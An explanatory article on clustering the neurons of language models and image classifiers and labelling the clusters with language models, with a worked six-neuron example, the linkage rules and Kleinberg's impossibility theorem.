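# Clustering neurons and labelling the clusters with language models

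## Grouping neurons and naming the groups: the method and its parts

Neuron clustering with automatic labels is a technique in interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A clustering algorithm sorts the network's internal units into groups, without a list of functions to look for. A language model then reads some evidence about each group and writes a short label for it, such as "names of months". The main reason to do this is that networks have too many neurons for people to review one by one. In 2023 OpenAI published a written explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a small language model, which is far more than anyone will read. A few dozen labelled groups are more manageable. Researchers also hope that the groups match real divisions of labour inside the network, but this is much less certain.

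### Neurons, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a small feed-forward network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, which turns the vector $x$ into a longer hidden vector $h$ and back again:

$$h=\sigma(W_{in}x+b_{in}),\qquad \mathrm{MLP}(x)=W_{out}h+b_{out}$$

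Here $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function that pushes most negative values towards zero. A neuron is one coordinate of $h$, and its value on a token is its activation on that token. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) use this definition in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* and write the layer's output as a sum. Each neuron has one column of $W_{out}$ and adds that column multiplied by its activation, so a neuron at zero adds nothing. Researchers say that a neuron "fires" when its activation is large. A neuron that fired on "stop" in "I can't stop reading" and stayed near zero on almost everything else would be easy to label.

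Many neurons are harder to label because they are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, such as the names of months and closing brackets. The usual explanation is that a network represents concepts as features, which are directions in the space of activations, and may store more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. Researchers call this superposition. For example, four neurons can hold six features if each feature activates a different pair of neurons. The pair identifies the feature as long as only one feature is active at a time, but each neuron responds to three features, so it looks polysemantic on its own.

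A sparse autoencoder is meant to undo the mixing. It is a small network with one hidden layer, trained to reproduce a model's activations while keeping nearly all of its own hidden units at zero. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) used autoencoders with up to 131,000 hidden units on the model Gemma 2 9B, and fewer than 60 of those units were active at once. Each hidden unit counts as a feature. One of theirs fires on "she", "her" and other words for a female person.

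### What a pipeline has to settle

Anyone who builds such a pipeline has to choose the units, the numbers that describe each unit, the algorithm that groups the units, and the evidence given to the labelling model.

The units may be MLP neurons or autoencoder features, and some studies cluster tokens in context instead. A result about one kind of unit does not automatically apply to another, since autoencoder training already encourages each feature to represent one concept.

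The description of each neuron matters at least as much, because it determines which neurons count as similar. A neuron's weights show which input pattern excites it and what it writes to the output, and they can be read without any text. Its activations over a collection of texts show when it fires. Yu and colleagues average a neuron's absolute activation over each text, so 7,000 texts give a list of 7,000 numbers per neuron. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuron by how much each input token contributed to its activation and how much the neuron contributed to each candidate next token. A pipeline can also group written descriptions of the units. Two neurons can be similar under one kind of description and different under another. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops, which might signal that the next word needs a capital letter or might count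 sentences. Two neurons that did these different jobs would have identical activations but quite different effects.

*Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026), which clusters tokens by their activations, gives the labelling model a typical set of evidence: the cluster's tokens, example sentences and the next tokens that the full model predicts. The label must be two to six words long, which leaves little room to describe a cluster with two functions.

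### Five families of clustering algorithm

K-means represents each cluster by its centre $\mu_k$, the mean of its members, and minimises the total squared distance from units to their centres:

$$\sum_{k}\sum_{x\in C_k}\lVert x-\mu_k\rVert^2$$

The algorithm starts from an initial set of centres, assigns every unit to the nearest one, recomputes the centres, and repeats until the centres stop changing. The sum never rises, but the algorithm may stop at a local minimum rather than the global one, so different initial centres can give different clusters.

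Bottom-up hierarchical clustering starts with every unit in a cluster of its own, merges the two closest clusters, and repeats until one is left. The record of merges is a tree, the dendrogram, and a cut through it at some height gives a flat set of clusters. Each step minimises the distance between the two clusters that merge, under a linkage rule that defines that distance. In Ward's version it is the amount by which the merge would raise the k-means sum:

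$$\frac{|A||B|}{|A|+|B|}\lVert \mu_A-\mu_B\rVert^2$$

The algorithm never revisits a merge, so an early mistake stays in the tree.

Spectral clustering works on a graph. Each unit is a node, and the edge between two units carries a weight for their similarity. A good partition should cut through little edge weight, but *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (2007) points out that minimising the cut alone often just snips a single node off the rest. The usual objectives therefore take cluster size into account. RatioCut divides by the number of members:

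$$\sum_{k}\frac{\mathrm{cut}(C_k,\text{rest})}{|C_k|}$$

The normalised cut divides by the total edge weight at the cluster's nodes instead. *A Performance Guarantee for Spectral Clustering* (2020) notes that minimising RatioCut exactly is NP-hard, so no fast exact method is known. Spectral clustering solves an easier version of the problem. It uses the graph Laplacian $L=D-W$, where $W$ holds the edge weights and $D$ holds each node's total edge weight. It computes the eigenvectors of $L$ with the $k$ smallest eigenvalues, uses them as new coordinates for the units, and runs k-means on those coordinates to get the clusters. This can recover long or curved clusters that k-means on the original coordinates would split.

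Density-based clustering looks for regions where units lie close together and treats the thin space between them as a border. A unit out in the thin space counts as noise and joins no cluster. HDBSCAN, a hierarchical version, raises a density threshold $\lambda$ (one divided by distance) and records how clusters split and lose members as it rises, which yields a tree. From that tree it selects the non-overlapping clusters with the greatest total stability, where the stability of a cluster $C$ is

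$$\sum_{x\in C}(\lambda_x-\lambda_C)$$

with $\lambda_C$ the density at which the cluster appears and $\lambda_x$ the density at which unit $x$ drops out of it. A cluster scores well if many members stay together over a wide range of thresholds. The researcher sets a minimum cluster size and lets the number of clusters follow.

Community detection also starts from a graph, and looks for groups of nodes with more edge weight among themselves than chance would produce. The common measure is modularity:

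$$Q=\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j\ \text{in the same group}}\left(w_{ij}-\frac{d_i d_j}{2m}\right)$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight between nodes $i$ and $j$, $d_i$ is the total weight at node $i$, and $m$ is the total weight in the graph. The Leiden algorithm increases a score of this kind by moving nodes between groups, collapsing each group into a single node, and repeating. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) uses millions of prompts to build a graph that links neurons that matter for the same prompts, and applies Leiden to it.

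| Family | Needs the number of clusters in advance | Can leave a unit unassigned | Returns a tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | Yes | No | No |
| Bottom-up hierarchical | No, the cut sets it afterwards | No | Yes |
| Spectral | Yes | No | No |
| Density-based | No | Yes | HDBSCAN does, plain DBSCAN does not |
| Community detection | No, though a resolution setting shifts it | No, an isolated node forms its own group | Not usually |

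In their standard forms, all five methods put each unit in at most one cluster. If four neurons represent six features, each with a different pair of neurons, these methods cannot recover the six pairs because each neuron belongs to three of them.

### The silhouette score

Since a clustering algorithm will return clusters from almost any data, researchers want a number for how well the clusters separate. The silhouette score compares a unit's closeness to its own cluster with its closeness to the nearest other one. For unit $i$, let $a(i)$ be its mean distance to the other members of its cluster. Let $b(i)$ be its mean distance to the members of another cluster, taken for whichever other cluster makes that mean smallest. Then

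$$s(i)=\frac{b(i)-a(i)}{\max\{a(i),b(i)\}}$$

With $a=2$ and $b=5$ the score is 0.6. A score near 0 means that the unit lies on the border between two clusters, and a negative score means that it is closer to another cluster than to its own. The mean over all units scores the whole clustering, and some researchers use it to choose the number of clusters. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) does this when it clusters the image patches that excite a single vision neuron, so that the neuron can have one label for each kind of patch.

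Real neurons do not separate cleanly by this measure. Arora and colleagues tried nine clustering methods on the neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses for questions about state capitals, and the mean silhouettes ran from −0.18 to 0.27. A tight cluster with a high silhouette can also mix two functions, for example if every neuron in it fires on both months and closing brackets.

### Writing a label and scoring it

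The practice of having one language model explain the neurons of another goes back to Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a team at OpenAI. They took GPT-2 XL as the model to explain. GPT-4 served as the explainer: it received texts on which a neuron fired strongly, with the activations, and wrote a short explanation. GPT-4 also served as the simulator, which received only the explanation and new text and predicted the neuron's activation on every token. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), the team set negative activations to zero and scaled the rest to whole numbers from 0 to 10. The score is the Pearson correlation between true activations $a_t$ and simulated ones $\hat a_t$, over all tokens of all test texts:

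$$r=\frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

Take a made-up neuron that fires on "stop" after a negation, and two candidate labels for it:

| | I | can't | stop | reading | at | the | bus | stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Simulated from "the word 'stop'" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
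| Simulated from "'stop' after a negation" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first label scores 0.62 and the second 0.98. Without the bus stop in the test text, the two labels would tie, which is a weakness of the method. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, uses nearly the same example to argue that simulation favours labels that are too broad. Bills and colleagues had already encountered this problem. They credit Leo Gao with discovering a "don't stop" neuron and with being the first to notice that the explanations were overly broad.

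Correlation measures when a neuron fires, but not how its firing affects the model's output. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes a stricter test that the OpenAI team also devised. It replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones while the model runs, then compares the model's output with the original. The score is 1 if the output does not change and 0 if the simulated values do no better than the neuron's average activation. This test took a lot of compute, so the team mostly relied on correlation, which it found to be a reasonable proxy.

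The results were poor, as OpenAI itself said. A little over 1,000 neurons, roughly one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. Atkinson and Feucht report that the average neuron in layer 10 scored 0.147, while directions that the team had tuned to be explainable averaged 0.718. Some of that gap was guaranteed because the tuning targeted the same score, but a gap this wide is what one would expect if combinations of neurons represent concepts. Despite these results, *NeuronScope* (2026), a method for explaining polysemantic neurons, still scores its explanations by the same correlation on held-out text.

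Simulation is slow because it needs a prediction for every token. Detection, which Paulo and colleagues introduced, needs only a judgement for each text. The scorer receives a label and a mixed list of texts, and picks out the texts on which the unit fires. A common summary is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of firing texts that the scorer accepts and the share of other texts that it rejects. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) uses the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a random firing text ranks above a random non-firing one. With Llama 70B as the scorer, Paulo and colleagues put the cost of detection at 588 dollars per 100,000 features, against 3,600 to 18,700 for simulation. Detection seems to match human ratings about as well as simulation does, with rank correlations of 0.59 and 0.60 respectively. Fuzzing, a variant in which the scorer judges whether marked tokens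 in each text fit the label, reached 0.69.

But detection also favours broad labels. Randomly drawn texts rarely contain the word "stop", so a scorer given the label "the word 'stop'" will correctly reject nearly all of them. EleutherAI suggests a harder test that uses near misses drawn from texts that activate similar features.

A scorer can do well at fuzzing without reading the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored fuzzing runs for 500 features of GPT-2 small on the public site Neuronpedia. The site crops each positive example around the token where the feature peaks, so a rule can simply answer "yes" whenever the centre token is marked. This rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the site's code, and part of that reconstruction is uncertain,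 but a rule that only counts marks does not depend on that part and reached 0.969. Detection does not use marks, so these rules cannot be applied to it. A score of 0.84 means little without knowing what a shuffled label would score on the same items.

### From one neuron to a cluster

The explainer can use a single neuron's activations directly because there is only one per token. A cluster of fifty neurons has fifty activations per token, which the method must summarize before a language model can write a label.

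Arora and colleagues average the members' profiles and then run the explainer and simulator on the average. This average can hide what some members do. Suppose that in a cluster of ten neurons, eight fire at 10 on months and two fire at 10 on closing brackets. On a text of ten tokens with two months and two closing brackets, the average activation is 8 on each month and 2 on each bracket. A simulator given the label "months" that predicts 10 on the months and 0 elsewhere scores 0.97 against the average, but the same prediction scores −0.25 against either bracket neuron. If one neuron promotes a next word and another suppresses it equally, their effects also average to zero. Arora and colleagues count pairs with opposing effects as a fault in a clustering.

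Yu and colleagues rank texts by the average activation of a cluster's neurons and pass the highest-ranked ones to a language model. In the ten-neuron cluster this would be worse than averaging, because texts full of months would top the list and the brackets would never reach the labelling model. Paulo and colleagues saw a similar effect with single features. Labels written from the top examples were specific but failed on weaker activations, while labels written from examples across the whole range were sometimes too vague to be useful.

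A pipeline can also label each member first and have a language model summarise the labels. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) does this within a single neuron, splitting its weights into several parts and describing each part before summarising the descriptions. Its prompt asks for one compressed description of at most 50 words that touches on the neuron's diverse features and avoids phrases like "various textual patterns". These demands conflict, and when a summary has to cover fifty members instead of a few parts, the unusual members are the easiest to leave out.

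Some labelling rules allow a label to leave out part of its cluster. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025), which clusters training examples, labels a cluster with the smallest set of word classes that covers 70% of its members, so up to 30% can be left out. A label can also fit its own cluster well but fail to distinguish it from another. *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents* (2025) attributes this to labelling clusters one at a time, with nothing to rule out duplicates. Yu and colleagues put the texts of all their clusters into a single prompt, which at least lets the language model contrast them.

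One way to check a label is to draw cluster members at random, rather than taking the top-ranked ones, and count how many fit it. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) did this for twelve clusters of tokens in context, with 30 random samples from each. In seven clusters, more than 90% of the samples matched the theme, and only one cluster fell below 75%. The samples that didn't match were often closely related to the theme. For example, a cluster for months and seasons also held years and the word "date". For neurons, the check can be a detection test, in which a scorer receives the cluster's label and has to pick out its neurons from a list that also contains neurons from outside the cluster.

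## A worked example: the tree built from six neurons

Nobody knows the correct grouping of the neurons in a real network, so it is hard to tell whether a clustering algorithm has found it. This example uses six made-up neurons whose functions are known. Each neuron is represented by its average activation on each text. Let $a$ measure how much a text mentions months and $b$ how many closing brackets it contains, and suppose that the two are independent and have equal variance. Neurons 1 and 2 equal $a$, and neurons 3 and 4 equal $b$. Neuron 5 equals $a+b$, so it is polysemantic, and neuron 6 equals $-a$. All values are deviations from the neuron's mean, so neuron 6 could be usually active but less active on texts that mention months.

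Neuron 5 correlates with neuron 1 at 0.707. The covariance of $a+b$ with $a$ is just the variance of $a$, while the standard deviation of $a+b$ is $\sqrt2$ times that of $a$, which gives $r=1/\sqrt2$. A common way to turn correlations into distances is $1-r$, which runs from 0 for identical neurons to 2 for exact opposites. In this table the numbers above the diagonal are correlations and the numbers below it are distances:

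| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | – | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.707 | −1 |
| **2** | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0.707 | −1 |
| **3** | 1 | 1 | – | 1 | 0.707 | 0 |
| **4** | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | 0.707 | 0 |
| **5** | 0.293 | 0.293 | 0.293 | 0.293 | – | −0.707 |
| **6** | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.707 | – |

### Four linkage rules, four trees

For the distance between two clusters, single linkage takes the closest pair with one neuron in each, complete linkage takes the furthest pair, and average linkage takes the mean over all such pairs:

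$$\ell_{\text{single}}(A,B)=\min_{x\in A,\,y\in B} d(x,y),\qquad \ell_{\text{complete}}(A,B)=\max_{x\in A,\,y\in B} d(x,y),\qquad \ell_{\text{average}}(A,B)=\frac{1}{|A||B|}\sum_{x\in A,\,y\in B}d(x,y)$$

Ward linkage, which uses the rise in the k-means sum, needs squared Euclidean distances. If every neuron is scaled to unit variance, the mean squared difference between two neurons is $2(1-r)$, so the Ward cost of merging two single neurons is $1-r$. Murtagh and Legendre (2011), in *Ward's Hierarchical Clustering Method*, found that two R functions, both offered as Ward's method, gave different results from the same distances because one expected squared distances and the other squared its input itself. A program that squares its input needs $\sqrt{1-r}$ as input.

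All four rules first merge neuron 1 with 2 and neuron 3 with 4, at height 0. Neuron 5 is then equally close to both pairs, and a program that merges two clusters at a time has to break the tie arbitrarily. Suppose neuron 5 goes to the months pair:

| Linkage | Next merge | Then | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | {1,2,5} at 0.293 | {1,2,3,4,5} at 0.293 | 6 joins at 1 |
| Average | {1,2,5} at 0.293 | {1,2,3,4,5} at 0.764 | 6 joins at 1.541 |
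| Complete | {1,2,5} at 0.293 | {1,2,3,4,5} or {3,4,6} at 1 | everything at 2 |
| Ward | {1,2,5} at 0.391 | {3,4,6} at 1.333 | everything at 2.569 |

The tie makes no difference under single linkage. Neuron 5 connects the month neurons to the bracket neurons, so neurons 1 to 5 are in one cluster at 0.293, and a cut at 0.5 returns {1,2,3,4,5} and {6}. Joining groups through an intermediate unit like this is called chaining, and a single polysemantic neuron is enough to merge two unrelated functions.

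Average linkage resists this because it also counts the four pairs at distance 1. The distance between {1,2,5} and {3,4} is $(4\times1+2\times0.293)/6=0.764$, so a cut at 0.5 gives {1,2,5}, {3,4} and {6}. The two functions stay separate, but only because an arbitrary choice put neuron 5 entirely in the first cluster.

Complete linkage produces a second tie, because the furthest pair between {1,2,5} and {3,4} is at distance 1, as is the furthest pair between {6} and {3,4}. The program may therefore group neuron 6, the neuron for an absence of months, with the unrelated bracket neurons, 3 and 4. Ward linkage groups them without a tie, because the Ward criterion is 1.333 for adding neuron 6 to {3,4} and 1.678 for merging {1,2,5} with {3,4}. If neuron 5 had joined the bracket pair instead, neuron 6 would have joined last under both rules, so the arbitrary choice about neuron 5 also affects where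 neuron 6 goes.

Exact ties are rare in measured activations, but near ties are common, and small errors then determine which clusters merge first. Carlsson and Mémoli (2010), in *Characterization, Stability and Convergence of Hierarchical Clustering Methods*, construct five points from which complete linkage builds three different trees, depending on the order in which the points are listed. They avoid this by merging all tied clusters at once. On the six neurons, this would avoid an arbitrary choice about where neuron 5 goes, but it would not help, because all four rules would merge {1,2}, {5} and {3,4} into one cluster at the first tie. Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance*, prove that any method that always produces two-way splits must depend on how the units are numbered.

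### What the labelling model would be shown

Suppose that a pipeline averages the activations in each cluster and gives a language model the texts with the highest averages.

| Cluster | Where it comes from | Average activation | Texts at the top of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2,3,4,5} | Single linkage, cut at 0.5 | $0.6a+0.6b$ | Many months and many brackets |
| {1,2,5} | Average linkage, cut at 0.5 | $a+0.33b$ | Many months, often with brackets |
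| {3,4} | Average linkage, cut at 0.5 | $b$ | Many brackets |
| {3,4,6} | Ward, or one outcome of complete linkage, cut into two clusters | $0.67b-0.33a$ | Many brackets and few months |
| {6} | Single or average linkage, cut at 0.5 | $-a$ | Few or no months |

The five-neuron cluster is the most misleading. Its top texts contain many months and brackets, so a plausible label is "dates in brackets", but no neuron in the cluster has that function. Even the correct label, "months and closing brackets", doesn't show that some neurons respond to months and others to closing brackets. A simulator that predicted $a+b$ would correlate perfectly with the cluster average but at only 0.71 with each of neurons 1 to 4.

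For {1,2,5} the likely label is "months", which correlates with the cluster average at 0.95. A reader couldn't tell from that score that neuron 5 also responds to brackets. "Closing brackets" scores 0.89 for {3,4,6}, but 0 for neuron 6 alone. If neuron 6 is alone in its cluster, the labelling model gets a list of texts that have only one thing in common, which is that none of them mentions a month. It would probably describe some other feature they share by chance.

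Neuron 6 carries the same information as neurons 1 and 2 with the sign reversed, and the distance $1-|r|$ joins all three at height 0. The cluster's average is then $(a+a-a)/3$, which ranks the texts exactly as neuron 1 does, so the label "months" would correlate at 1 with the average but at −1 with neuron 6. In a cluster of just neurons 1 and 6, the two would cancel out. This distance may suit a search for neurons that carry the same information, but it is a poor choice for finding neurons that do the same thing. Arora and colleagues have measured how often real clusterings mix opposites. The distance also does not help with neuron 5, which is now 0.293 from every other neuron, so single linkage puts all six in one cluster at that height.

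### Tree distances and overlap

The height at which two neurons first share a cluster is their cophenetic distance. Cophenetic distances always form an ultrametric, which means that for any three units

$$u(x,z)\le\max\{u(x,y),\,u(y,z)\}$$

The two largest of the three distances among any three units are equal. Distances with this property are called ultrametrics. Carlsson and Mémoli show that ultrametrics and dendrograms correspond one to one, so a tree can represent these distances and no others.

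Neurons 1, 3 and 5 break the rule. Neuron 5 is 0.293 from each of the others, so an ultrametric would need neurons 1 and 3 to be at most 0.293 apart, but they are 1 apart. Every tree must distort at least one of these distances. Single linkage shrinks the distance between neurons 1 and 3 to 0.293, which makes months and brackets look alike. Average linkage increases the distance between neurons 3 and 5 to 0.764, which hides the bracket half of neuron 5. No other linkage rule can fix this, because a tree cannot represent neuron 5 belonging with both pairs while the pairs stay separate. Real polysemantic neurons pose the same problem, but with more than two functions each.

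The cophenetic correlation measures the total distortion. The University of Washington's *hierarchical cluster analysis* defines it as the correlation between the original distances and the heights at which the pairs merge. Across the 15 pairs formed by the six neurons, it is 0.81 for single linkage and 0.85 for average linkage. Complete linkage scores 0.85 if neuron 6 joins last and 0.65 if it joins the bracket neurons, so a low score reveals that mistake. The correlation does not reveal the loss of overlap, since average linkage scores 0.85 whichever pair neuron 5 joins, and the single-linkage tree, which merges the two functions at once, scores only slightly lower.

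The clusters also depend on the height of the cut. In the average-linkage tree, a cut at 0.2 gives four clusters, a cut at 0.5 gives three, and a cut at 1 gives two, one of which mixes months with brackets. The tree alone does not determine which grouping to use. A common approach is to cut where there is a wide gap between merge heights. The widest gap here, between 0.764 and 1.541, gives the two clusters that include the mixed one.

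### A hundred weak neurons

Pairwise distances can also miss a function altogether if many neurons each carry a little of it. Let each of 100 neurons equal $0.1c$ plus its own independent noise, where $c$ is a signal with unit variance and the noise has variance 0.99. Every neuron then has unit variance, and any two of them correlate at $0.1\times0.1=0.01$. The noise largely cancels in the mean of all 100, however, while the signal does not:

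$$\mathrm{corr}(\text{mean},\,c)=\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{0.01+0.99/100}}=0.71$$

A single neuron correlates with $c$ at only 0.1. With a thousand such neurons the mean would correlate at 0.95.

In a dendrogram these neurons would be 0.99 apart, and unrelated neurons would be 1 apart. That difference of 0.01 is smaller than the measurement error, since an estimated correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.012 with 7,000 texts, the number Yu and colleagues used. Even if the cluster were found, its silhouette score would be about 0.01.

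Ward linkage does somewhat better in theory. With two such groups of 100 neurons, one for $c$ and one for an independent signal, and exact correlations, every Ward merge within a group has a height of 0.99 and the final merge has a height of 1.99. The gap is large because Ward linkage gives more weight to a difference between centres when the clusters are large. Average linkage would give heights of 0.99 and 1. But the first Ward merges still compare single neurons, at 0.99 against 1, so noise can cause wrong merges that are never undone. Methods that look for directions instead of groups, such as sparse autoencoders, do not depend on any pair of neurons being alike.

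### Resampling and shuffled data

The bottom-up algorithm always makes $n-1$ merges for $n$ units, as Murtagh and Legendre note. Running it on a thousand neurons of pure noise would still produce a complete tree with 999 merges, so the tree alone is no evidence that the neurons fall into groups.

One check is to rebuild the tree on different samples of texts and count how often each pair of neurons lands in the same cluster. Neuron 5 is tied between the months pair and the bracket pair, and random differences between samples would break the tie. With average linkage and a cut at 0.5, it would join the months pair in about half of the samples and the bracket pair in the rest. Neurons 1 and 2 would be together every time. The even split for neuron 5 suggests that it belongs to both groups, which no single tree could show.

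Single linkage would put neurons 1 to 5 together in practically every sample, but a stable cluster can still be wrong. Carlsson and Mémoli prove that small changes in the distances cause only small changes in single-linkage heights, and that complete and average linkage have no such guarantee. In the complete-linkage tree for the six neurons, for example, if neuron 5 is with the months pair, a tiny change in the distances tied at 1 can move the height at which months and brackets merge from 1 to 2. Carlsson and Mémoli call it seemingly paradoxical that practitioners usually choose complete or average linkage although single linkage has the better theory. One reason may be that single linkage can consistently give the same wrong result, as it does here with neuron 5.

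Another check is to shuffle each neuron's activations across the texts, independently of the other neurons, and cluster again. Shuffling keeps each neuron's distribution but destroys the relations between neurons, so any structure in the new tree is an artefact. If the real merge heights or silhouettes look no better than the shuffled ones, the clusters are not worth labelling. Passing the check shows only that the neurons are correlated, not that they form separate groups. A single trend shared by all the neurons, such as activation rising with text length, would be enough to pass.

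Whether a comparison with shuffled data reveals structure also depends on the statistic used. For the hundred weak neurons, the lowest merges would look much like those in shuffled data. The variance of their summed activations would be 199, against 100 after shuffling, and 7,000 texts are more than enough to detect that difference. But this test requires knowing in advance which hundred neurons to sum.

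### Kleinberg's theorem

A cleverer algorithm would not necessarily remove these choices. Kleinberg (2002) proved in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* that no method of dividing units into a single set of clusters can have all three of these reasonable-sounding properties. Scale invariance means that multiplying every distance by the same number leaves the clusters unchanged. Richness means that every possible grouping is the answer for some set of distances. Consistency means that the clusters stay the same if distances within them shrink and distances between them grow.

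By richness, some set of distances $d_1$ puts everything in one cluster, and another set $d_2$ gives several clusters. If we multiply $d_2$ by a small enough positive number, all its distances fall below the smallest distance in $d_1$. By scale invariance, these scaled distances still give several clusters. But we can also get them from $d_1$ by only shrinking distances within its single cluster, so by consistency they must give one cluster, which is a contradiction.

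Kleinberg also showed that any two of the properties can hold together, using three ways of cutting a single-linkage tree as examples. Stopping at a fixed number of clusters violates richness. Cutting at a fixed height, such as 0.5, violates scale invariance. Cutting at a fixed fraction of the largest distance violates consistency, because moving one distant unit further away raises the cut and can merge clusters elsewhere.

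The theorem is about rules that must work for every possible set of distances, so it does not imply that a particular network has no real groups of neurons, or that a particular clustering of them is wrong. People also dispute the axioms. Kuroda and colleagues call consistency the most contentious, because shrinking the distances inside a cluster unevenly can create two tight subclusters that the method must not separate. *A Uniqueness Theorem for Clustering* (2012) avoids the impossibility by relaxing one of the axioms, and reports an earlier argument that the contradiction comes from Kleinberg's formalism rather than from our intuitions about clusters.

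A tree avoids the contradiction because it can contain both the big cluster and its parts. Kuroda and colleagues restate the axioms for trees, so that consistency only requires the clusters of a partition to remain somewhere in the tree. They also require that the numbering of the units not affect the result. Infinitely many methods satisfy all these axioms, but the only classic linkage rule that does is single linkage, in the version that merges all tied clusters at once. According to *Clustering strategy and method selection* (2015), Jardine and Sibson listed a set of supposedly natural axioms in 1971 and found that only single linkage satisfied them. These results don't make single linkage a good choice for polysemantic neurons, because the axioms do not penalise chaining.

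Kleinberg's theorem applies again once someone cuts the tree, as Kuroda and colleagues point out, because a tree followed by a cutting rule is a way of producing a single set of clusters. A pipeline that writes one label per cluster has to make such a cut, unless it labels the nodes of the whole tree.

Kuroda and colleagues describe a stricter kind of tree, which includes a cluster only if all distances inside it are smaller than all distances to the outside by a chosen margin. They prove that every method satisfying their axioms finds such clusters if the separation is wide enough. With a margin of one half, the tree for the six neurons would contain only the clusters {1,2} and {3,4} below the root. Neurons 5 and 6 would join the others only at the root.

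## Clusters found in the weights of image classifiers and language models

A pipeline can group neurons by the weights that connect them, rather than by their activations on texts as in the worked example. Most research on this dates from before 2024, when few people asked language models to label clusters. The early studies used image classifiers. Researchers had no labels to judge the clusters by, so they compared them with clusters in shuffled networks and with random groups of neurons.

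### The normalised cut

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) represents a trained network as a graph. Every neuron is a node, including the input pixels and the output classes. The edge between two neurons in adjacent layers is weighted by the absolute value of their connection, so a connection that excites counts the same as an equally strong one that suppresses. In a convolutional network (CNN), which slides small filters across an image, each node is a channel, the output of one filter at all positions. The weight of the edge between two channels is the sum of the absolute values of the filter weights that link them.

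Spectral clustering then looks for a partition with a low normalised cut, or n-cut:

$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\dots,X_k)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\overline{X_i})}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}$$

Here $W(X_i,\overline{X_i})$ is the total weight of the edges that leave cluster $X_i$. The volume $\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$ sums the edge weights at each neuron in the cluster, so it counts internal edges twice. For example, if four neurons in successive layers are connected in a chain by weights of 9, −2 and 9, splitting the chain in the middle cuts an edge of weight $|-2|=2$. Each half has volume 20, so the n-cut is $2/20+2/20=0.2$. Splitting off the first neuron gives an n-cut of $9/9+9/31\approx1.29$.

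The n-cut divided by the number of clusters is roughly the share of a cluster's edge weight that connects it to other clusters. Filan and colleagues mostly used 12 clusters. If neurons were assigned at random to 12 equal clusters, eleven twelfths of the weight would connect to other clusters, giving an n-cut of about 11. Untrained MLPs with four hidden layers had n-cuts of 10.2 to 10.4, because spectral clustering finds slightly better partitions even in random weights.

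Training also changes the distribution of the weights, and a few large weights among many small ones can lower the n-cut even if the weights aren't arranged in a meaningful way. To rule this out, Filan and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and clustered every shuffled network. This table gives some of their results. MNIST is a dataset of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 and ImageNet contain photographs. VGG and Inception are families of convolutional networks. Dropout switches off random neurons during training, L1 and L2 regularisation penalise large weights, and pruning here removes 90% of the weights.

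| Network and data | Training | n-cut | Mean after shuffling | Networks below all their shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | No regularisation | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, MNIST | Pruning | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, MNIST | Dropout and pruning | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, MNIST | L1 and pruning | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| Small CNN, MNIST | L2 | 8.05 | 10.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Small CNN, MNIST | Dropout and pruning | 10.27 | 10.07 | 0 of 5 |
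| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Dropout | 8.84 | 8.28 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Dropout and pruning | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | Trained by others | 7.80 | 8.21 | One network, p = 0.01 |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | Trained by others | 2.91 | 2.94 | One network, p = 0.02 |

The results depend on the network and how it was trained. All six ImageNet networks had lower n-cuts than nearly all of their shuffles, but some differences were tiny, such as 4.13 against 4.19 for ResNet-50. Even in the MLPs with dropout and pruning, about 70% of a cluster's edge weight went to other clusters, compared with 77% after shuffling, so the clusters are far from separate modules. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular*, a 2020 forerunner of this work, used "modularity" and "clusterability" as synonyms for a low n-cut, which makes the clusters sound more separate than they are.

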